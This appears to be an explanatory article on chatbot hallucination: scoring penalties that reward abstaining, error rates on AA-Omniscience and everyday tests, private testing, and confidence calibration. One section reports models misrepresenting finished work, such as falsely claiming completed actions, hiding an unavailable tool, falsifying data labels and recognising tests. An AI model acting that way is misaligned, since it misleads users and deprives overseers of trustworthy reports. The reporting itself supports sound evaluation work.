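With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because it would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. Penalties of 0, 1 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%. The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which gives 67%. Giving partial credit equal to the threshold for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

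Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first. Otherwise, it abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated: alone → with remedy | Score, penalty of 1 stated: alone → with remedy |
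|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. It cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but also lowered its accuracy by ten points, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. The remedy improved every score when there was a stated penalty for wrong answers.

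It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9, and slightly at a stated penalty of 0. The result at 0 is less impressive because the researchers changed the remedy for that condition. The model was told to guess, so it couldn't abstain and instead picked the better of its two answers.

The scores without the remedy are more relevant to users. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right, even though answering was only worthwhile when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Asking a chatbot to answer only if it is 90% sure is therefore worth trying, but its answers may still be right much less than 90% of the time. The test used older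 models, default settings and a single set of questions, so the results are a poor guide to which company's model is best.

### Objections

The mathematics describes a much simpler situation than real chatbot use. It classes every response as valid or wrong, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as an entirely invented one, and there is no separate category for a hedged guess. An earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, was simpler still. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it had no prompts and counted a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the kind of text the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theory adds prompts and abstentions, but I'd still use it to predict which kinds of facts models are more likely to get wrong, not to estimate a particular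 chatbot's error rate.

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't need to have memorized an obituary. Search removes many such errors, but some facts aren't online, and a search can return the wrong document. If the search fails, the usual scoring still favors a guess. Naboulsi cites a study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though the tools look up cases in a database before answering.

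Other errors have little to do with missing facts. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues classify this error as the fault of a poor model, and their first theorem covers it. The argument about incentives helps less here, because even a large penalty won't make a model abstain if it makes a reasoning error and nothing in its calculations signals doubt.

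In a published rebuttal, *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their view, a transformer can only continue patterns of words and can't detect that it lacks a fact, so no change of incentives can teach it when to abstain. They favor an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any claim the database doesn't support. They report that their checker prevented every false answer in their tests.

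The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's results. The model declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and was right about twice as often as o4-mini on those it answered. It could hardly have done so without some usable signal of which facts it lacked. Researchers at Anthropic have found what looks like such a signal. The model they studied had an internal circuit for "I don't know" that was on by default, and a signal of familiarity switched it off, as Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) explains. If a name was familiar but the model lacked the fact in question, the signal could misfire, and the model would make something up. Ackermann and Emanuilov are therefore right that a model can't always tell when to abstain, and a good external check can catch errors that it misses, but better incentives could still help.

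### Whether developers have changed the scoring

Some evaluations have at least partly adopted penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest, net score was also the key measure in the factual tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

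The choice of measure can affect which model looks better. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers, so it would have counted as an improvement by accuracy alone, but it also gave more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

At least one newer model seems to abstain often. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that an unreleased Google model had a 4.2% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. On a test that hard, a model could hardly make so few errors without declining many questions.

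Developers can also reward abstention too much in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes giving a model full credit for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. In the terms above, that sets the threshold at 100%, so a model could earn a perfect score by never answering. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *KARL* reports that even a smaller fixed reward for abstaining can leave a model stuck abstaining early in training, before it learns which questions it can answer.

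Kalai and colleagues wanted to go further and have the main benchmarks state in their questions a penalty for wrong answers. There is little sign of that so far. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, found that four dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for declining to answer. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures a different kind of reliability. It tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time, as Rojas (2026) explains in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

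## Estimating how often a model is wrong on questions like yours

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, has an error rate of 22%, 24% or 69% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, depending on what its errors are divided by. The test is a hard one of factual recall, and Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it. None of these rates is a good estimate for someone asking about a recipe or a train ticket, because the test's questions are much harder and the model can't search the web while answering them.

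### Three error rates from one test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has one short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. Another AI model grades the replies. It marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that says the model isn't certain as not attempted.

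Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, publishes three measures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate ignores the questions that the model got right. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is very different from how often it is wrong. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply by the share that the model didn't get right:

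share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

At 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate, a model gets 0.70 × 0.32, or about 22%, of all questions wrong. Subtracting Fable 5.1's published net score of 46 from its published accuracy of 68% also gives 22%. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, although it could be between 65% and 73% because the published figures are rounded. The model gave a partial answer or none on the remaining 10% of questions.

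A user who has just received a definite answer needs another figure, the share of definite answers that are wrong. For Fable 5.1, that share is 22 out of 90, or 24%.

A more knowledgeable model can easily have a higher hallucination rate than an ignorant one. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The formula gives 0.26 × 0.84, so Haiku also answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate looks far better than Fable 5.1's, but it gave only 16 right answers for every 22 wrong ones, so more than half of its definite answers were false. Fable 5.1 has a high rate partly because it knows so much that few questions are left in the denominator. (The two models took different versions of the test. The newer version is harder for most models, so the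 comparison probably flatters Haiku.)

### Answering more or declining more

Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports, at 4%. It therefore answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, but it must have declined or only partly answered around half of them, or more. Argon is not among the top three models by net score, so its score can't be above Fable 5.1's 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy is below about 49%.

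Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 59%. Here is how it compares with Fable 5.1 on a hundred questions (rounding takes Carbon's total to 101):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |
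| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. That makes Carbon the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone collecting ideas to look up later might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who copies figures straight into a contract should prefer Carbon, at least on questions like these.

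Fable 5.1's tendency to answer fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model without some of the safety filters, abstained less often than its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only about 2% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, though this was before version 1.1 of the benchmark came out in October 2026.

### Conditions that change the rate

AA-Omniscience is deliberately difficult. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. When they first published results, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the highest accuracy was 39%. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models themselves had not changed. Selecting hard questions is useful for comparing models, but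 it pushes the error rate far above what most people would see in daily use.

However, the test's instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and add that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Few people write that in an ordinary chat, so they may get even more guesses on equally hard questions.

Questions differ so much in difficulty that an overall error rate mostly reflects the mixture. Suppose that 80% of someone's questions concern common facts, on which the model is wrong 1% of the time, and 20% concern obscure ones, on which it is wrong 22% of the time. (The 1% is invented.) The overall rate is

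0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 22% = 5.2%

and about 85% of the errors come from the obscure fifth. If the person takes a new job and half of the questions become obscure, the rate rises to 11.5% without any change in the model.

The length of the answers matters too. Each AA-Omniscience question tests one fact, whereas a chatbot's reply may contain twenty. If each of the twenty independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of replies will contain at least one error, and a company could truthfully advertise either the rate per fact or the rate per reply.

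AA-Omniscience also gives models no documents or tools, so its figures measure only recall from memory. A chatbot with web access could look up coal coke in a table. A more relevant test for that chatbot would allow searching and count the errors that remain, such as treating an outdated page as current.

It can be hard to tell whether a published score belongs to the model that answers your questions. Most leading models have several effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score at any setting. OpenAI says it ran the tests in its research environment or through its service for programmers, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. According to a footnote, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in ordinary ChatGPT chats also differs slightly from the one in the comparison.

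Anthropic's products can switch models partway through a conversation. If Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, an older Claude model may answer instead. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with this fallback on. Someone who works in computer security may trigger the filters often, and so get many answers from a model with a different accuracy record.

Which model does best also depends on the subject. When Jackson and colleagues divided their results into six broad fields, three companies each had the top model in at least one. Someone who only asks legal questions should therefore look at the legal results before the overall ranking.

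### Error rates on everyday questions

Some groups have tested chatbots on questions the public might ask. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of the answers had errors serious enough that a voter who believed them might turn up on the wrong day or miss a deadline.

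The first percentage measures how often the chatbots were wrong, and the second is closer to how often relying on them could have made someone lose their vote. By these figures, more than half of the wrong answers had errors that probably wouldn't have mattered in practice.

The chatbots behind this average also had very different error rates. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. If the researchers asked each chatbot the same number of questions, the other four did so about 7% of the time on average. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the findings.

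Claude did poorly on this test even though Claude models have the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The two tests measure different abilities. A model can't rely on a memorized registration deadline, for example, because the deadline can change from one election to the next. The chatbot may also have been running a different Claude model from those at the top of the ranking. A voter who chose a chatbot by its score on expert trivia could easily have chosen one that answered election questions poorly.

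Chatbots made some of the same errors on British questions. Full Fact, an independent fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff hand-marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent from day to day, open about their sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic matters.

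Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed changes to policies or official figures. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This kind of error is easy to overlook because the answer can be right for most people who ask but wrong for someone in Scotland. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

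Asking the same questions every day reveals inconsistencies that a single round would miss. If a chatbot is right about a benefit rule on six days out of seven, most people who try it once will conclude that it is reliable on that rule. But repetition can't make 22 questions representative of everything people ask. Asking them daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but on only 22 subjects.

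Chatbots did much worse in an earlier trial. Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, and multiple models responded with misinformation both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the claims. A correct account on the web therefore wasn't always enough to prevent errors. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. The choice of questions would explain the contrast with the later report, because repetitions of a viral falsehood surround the truth online. Chatbots are likely to have a worse record on rumors than on questions such as how to renew a passport.

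Developers have far more real conversations to study than any outside group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured whether each new response contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was greatest at low effort settings.

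OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test should be much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations that were especially likely to produce errors. This choice may also exaggerate the new model's advantage. If some of the reported errors were Sol's own, the test includes questions that Sol is already known to have failed. A new model that was wrong equally often, but about different things, would do better on it.

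### Claims that a model makes about itself

A model's good score on factual recall is little evidence that it is honest or accurate about its own work. For example, if it reports that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, you can't check that in a textbook or on a website, because the claim is about what the model just did. This matters more as people give models longer tasks, because the final summary may be the only part they read.

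The launch post for Astra gives the best-known recent figure of this kind, a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities, such as offering to do something it can't do, rather than how often it gets facts wrong. OpenAI lists it under alignment, separately from its academic and professional tests. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do, and 12.2% is about three times 4.2%.

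The figure also changed on the day it came out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post from 3 September. Copies from 2:23 to 3:11 pm gave 4.2% for Astra. By 5:20 pm the figure was 2%, and Sol's had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. The next evening, both were back to their original values.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at another company, told Forlini that such late changes were common, but he wanted companies to explain them.

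A few percentage points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Chance could have halved that rate if the test had few items, but the system card doesn't give the number, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted. With 200 items, errors would have fallen from about eight to four, which could easily be luck. With 5,000, they would have fallen from 210 to 100, and there would have to be another cause. Without the number of items, outsiders can't tell which is more likely and should treat both 4.2% and 2% as rough.

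The system card has more direct evidence about how models report finished work. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks and checked their final messages for misleading statements, such as false claims that they had completed an action or checked a result. At the highest effort setting, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention this.

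Those ratios show clear progress, but they don't provide an error rate. The ratio would be the same whether Sol misreported 40% of the tasks and Astra 10%, or Sol 0.4% and Astra 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out an instruction its products use to discourage it, so even the underlying rates wouldn't apply to everyday programming.

In a simulation closer to ordinary use, OpenAI had both models redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor marked lower-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's. This category includes claiming more success or certainty than the work supports, but also other behavior, such as carelessness with permissions. The 13.62% therefore isn't the share of false reports, but it does suggest that minor problems are far from rare in this kind of work.

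Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a much larger difference in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, so asking a model whether its report is true won't always expose a false one. Apollo was cautious about Astra's low rate because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. In about 41% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

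### Testing a model on your own questions

Published error rates can help you choose a model, but a small private test often gives a better estimate for your own use. In such a test, you ask the model questions whose answers you already know and count the errors.

The best source of questions is past work. A bookkeeper might go through last year's files and list sixty questions that someone eventually settled. Facts you know by heart are less suitable because they are often widely known, and models make fewer errors on facts that appear in many places. It helps to write down the right answers before asking the model anything, and to include the awkward questions along with the routine ones.

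Your estimate will be more accurate if you ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. It also helps to use the same product, effort setting, web access and wording as in your normal work. A question that hints at the right answer will make the model look better than it is.

You can then mark each answer as right, wrong, partial or declined, using a rule for partial answers that you set in advance. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given, with declined questions counted separately. If the model and your notes disagree, the notes need checking too, because they may be out of date.

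Suppose that none of the answers is wrong. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of n answers without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

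p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 60 questions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. This means that a model with a 5% error rate would answer all 60 correctly less than one time in twenty.

The same method works if there are a few errors, with a larger number in place of 3.

| Errors found | Upper limit | With 60 answers | With 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
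| 0 | 3.0/n | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 13% | 2.6% |

A small test is much better at showing that a model is unreliable than that it is reliable. Twenty answers with no errors only put the error rate below about 15%, and it takes 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. But if the model gets six of the first twenty wrong, you don't need a longer test to see that it is unreliable on such questions. Declined questions weaken the result. If the model declines 12 of the 60 questions and gets the other 48 right, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/48, or just over 6%.

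All of this assumes that future questions resemble the ones in the sample. The bookkeeper's sixty questions might include 45 about payroll and 15 about pensions. If all the answers are right, the 5% limit applies to future questions with the same mix. For pensions alone, with only 15 answers, the limit is 20%. Someone about to take on several pension clients should add more pension questions before relying on the result.

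The answers also need to be reasonably independent. Twenty questions about one long contract may all depend on whether the model has understood a single clause, so they provide less evidence than twenty questions about different contracts. Asking one question sixty times, as Full Fact did, shows whether the model answers it consistently, but not how often the model is wrong on other questions.

When someone compares several chatbots, the winner may just have been lucky. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of answering twenty questions without an error. If someone tests five such chatbots, there is nearly an even chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The remedy is to test the winner again on new questions and use only the second result to estimate its error rate.

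## Judging how much a model's stated confidence tells you

If a private test shows that a model gets one pension question in ten wrong, you still don't know which answers to distrust. The model's own confidence could help if it tends to be lower on the wrong answers. Recent models are surprisingly good at giving wrong answers lower confidence when asked for a number on short trivia questions, but many still give a high number for almost every answer to very hard questions.

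### Five ways to get an estimate

The wording of an ordinary answer is the easiest estimate of a model's confidence to get, because the user doesn't have to ask for it. But words such as "definitely" and "I think" have no agreed scale, and a model may use them only because people usually write about the subject that way.

You can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and told them that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. The number is the model's estimate of its chance of being right, to the extent that it can put one into text.

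A model can give a different confidence estimate if it is asked after it has answered. A second request shows the model its finished answer and asks how likely it is to be right, so the model is judging a text instead of writing one. Researchers call this P(True) because in an early version the model replied "true" or "false", and they used the probability it gave to "true".

You can estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a number by asking the same question several times in separate conversations and counting how often the answers match. This measures how stable the answer is, so a mistake that the model makes every time looks like certainty. Training can also raise agreement without adding knowledge. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and earns rewards for good answers, can leave the model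 putting most of its probability on a single output.

A model calculates a probability for every token before writing it, and programmers can sometimes get these figures, though many commercial models don't provide them. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" measures fairly directly how strongly the model favored that option. *I-CALM* (2026) compares this figure with the model's stated confidence. Free text is harder to measure, because "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer but split the probability between them. For models that reason before answering, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer is usually settled by the time the model writes it down, so the final tokens look nearly certain even if the reasoning was shaky.

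*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because models learn how people express certainty without learning how often those people are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the small models it tested gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, and that token probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better. But *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which tested seven models on grading, found that self-reported confidence had the lowest calibration error of the methods it compared. These results are compatible, because a method can do well on calibration and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

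### Three scores for the same ten answers

Suppose that three models answer the same ten questions. Each gets seven right and three wrong, but they state different confidence. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | wrong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
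| 5 | right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | wrong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 7 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It is calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. All five of Model A's 90% answers are right, a gap of 10 points. Two of its five 50% answers (40%) are right, also a gap of 10 points, so its calibration error is 10 points. Model B's answers are all in one group, at 70%, and 70% of them are right, so its error is zero. Model C has no gap at 100%, but all three of its 90% answers are wrong, a gap of 90 points, so its weighted average is 27 points.

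The Brier score compares each answer's confidence with its result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the average of the squared differences, so lower is better:

Model A: (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 = 0.13

Model B: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Model C: (7 × 0² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.243

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6, so its AUROC is 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86.

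| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 10 points | 0 | 27 points |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.243 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no better than chance at finding the three errors (AUROC 0.50). Model C is badly overconfident, but anyone who has noticed that its 90% answers are usually wrong can find every error. A new user who takes the 90% literally will be misled three times.

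Calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a researcher put all of Model A's answers into one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 70%, and the calibration error would be zero. The Brier score doesn't require grouping, but it needs a baseline for comparison. Any source can get a score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) by stating its overall accuracy every time, as Model B does (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). A model with a higher Brier score than that would have scored better by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

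### Testing the methods against one another

In the most useful recent comparison, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues put 100 trivia questions from the TriviaQA set to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. (This is a different Meyer from the one who tested the doctors.) Each model gave a short answer with a number for its confidence, rated the finished answer in a second request, and then answered the question three more times. The researchers dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. DeepSeek got 90 of the other 99 right and Sonnet got 91.

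| Source of confidence | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: calibration error | Sonnet: AUROC | Sonnet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.03 | 0.937 | 0.05 |
| Number asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 0.13 | 0.959 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.06 | 0.790 | 0.14 |

Asking for a confidence number along with the answer takes almost no extra computation, and it worked about as well as any other method. Asking afterwards worked slightly better for Sonnet but made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 91%. Averaging the first number with the agreement score did not reliably help either model.

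Agreement did worst, largely because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these errors was about a boxer and another was about where ambulances originated. Three extra answers also allow only four possible scores, which produces many ties and lowers the AUROC. Asking twenty times would give a finer scale, but it wouldn't expose an error that the model makes every time.

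Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for confidence. One new version asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and another asked for the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. For someone who accepted answers at 80% or above and checked the rest, changing the request would have moved 4 to 9 of the 99 answers across that threshold. These shifts are a reason to use the same wording every time and to treat 78% and 82% as the same number.

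In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar report that a model internally represents how likely an answer is to be right separately from the confidence it will state. If so, a model can have useful information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect.

The AUROC figures above 0.9 depend on only eight or nine errors per model. The researchers also rechecked by hand only the answers that had been marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the automatic marking accepted still count as right. Marking a confident right answer wrong makes a model look more overconfident than it is. The rechecking raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%, partly because the answer key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight.

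Confidence was less helpful in longer text. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. The 83 claims that Wikipedia supported had an average confidence of 92%, and the five that it contradicted averaged 83%. One of the false claims had a confidence of at least 90%. Five is a very small sample, but the false claims did not stand out with confidence levels of 30% or 40%.

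### Figures for leading models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each. The last column below adds the yardstick from the ten-answer example.

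| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from repeating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three Brier scores are practically equal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview owes more of its score to being right often. Opus 4.6 and the volunteer made more mistakes but were better at assigning low confidence to them. Flash-Lite would have had a much better score if it had stated 55% confidence every time. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

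Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, with 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. Its makers ask each model for a confidence score along with its answer. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which last announced an update in September 2026, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Others include GPT-5.4 Pro, with 44.3% and 38 points, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 36.2% and 47 points. (The leaderboard squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.)

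A calibration error of 39 points is about what the top model would get if it stated 94% confidence for every answer. Two models just below it have nearly the same accuracy but very different calibration. The second-ranked model gets 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46.4% right with an error of 51 points.

These errors used to be larger. In early 2025, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of this improvement. If a model always stated 95% confidence, its calibration error would fall from 87 points to 40 as its accuracy rose from 8% to 55%, even though its stated confidence still wouldn't help distinguish its right answers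 from its wrong ones.

A low calibration error can be misleading too. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 points in April 2025, far below the 83 of its predecessor o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100 and got an error of 36. o3 had spread its scores widely, which lowered its average confidence on a test where it was usually wrong, but answers with high scores were not obviously more likely to be right.

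o3 was underconfident on easy school mathematics. It got 96.7% of the answers right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with an error of 24 points. When the researchers also asked it to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9 points.

The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its makers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, and people also look overconfident when tested on questions selected to be tricky. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers have been revising it since.

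### How training changes confidence

Pretraining pushes a base model toward calibrated probabilities, because miscalibrated ones make its predictions worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a formal proof that this kind of training leads to calibration, and measurements showing that pretrained models are roughly calibrated. This calibration applies to the probabilities of tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will write "70%" when its chance of being right is 70%.

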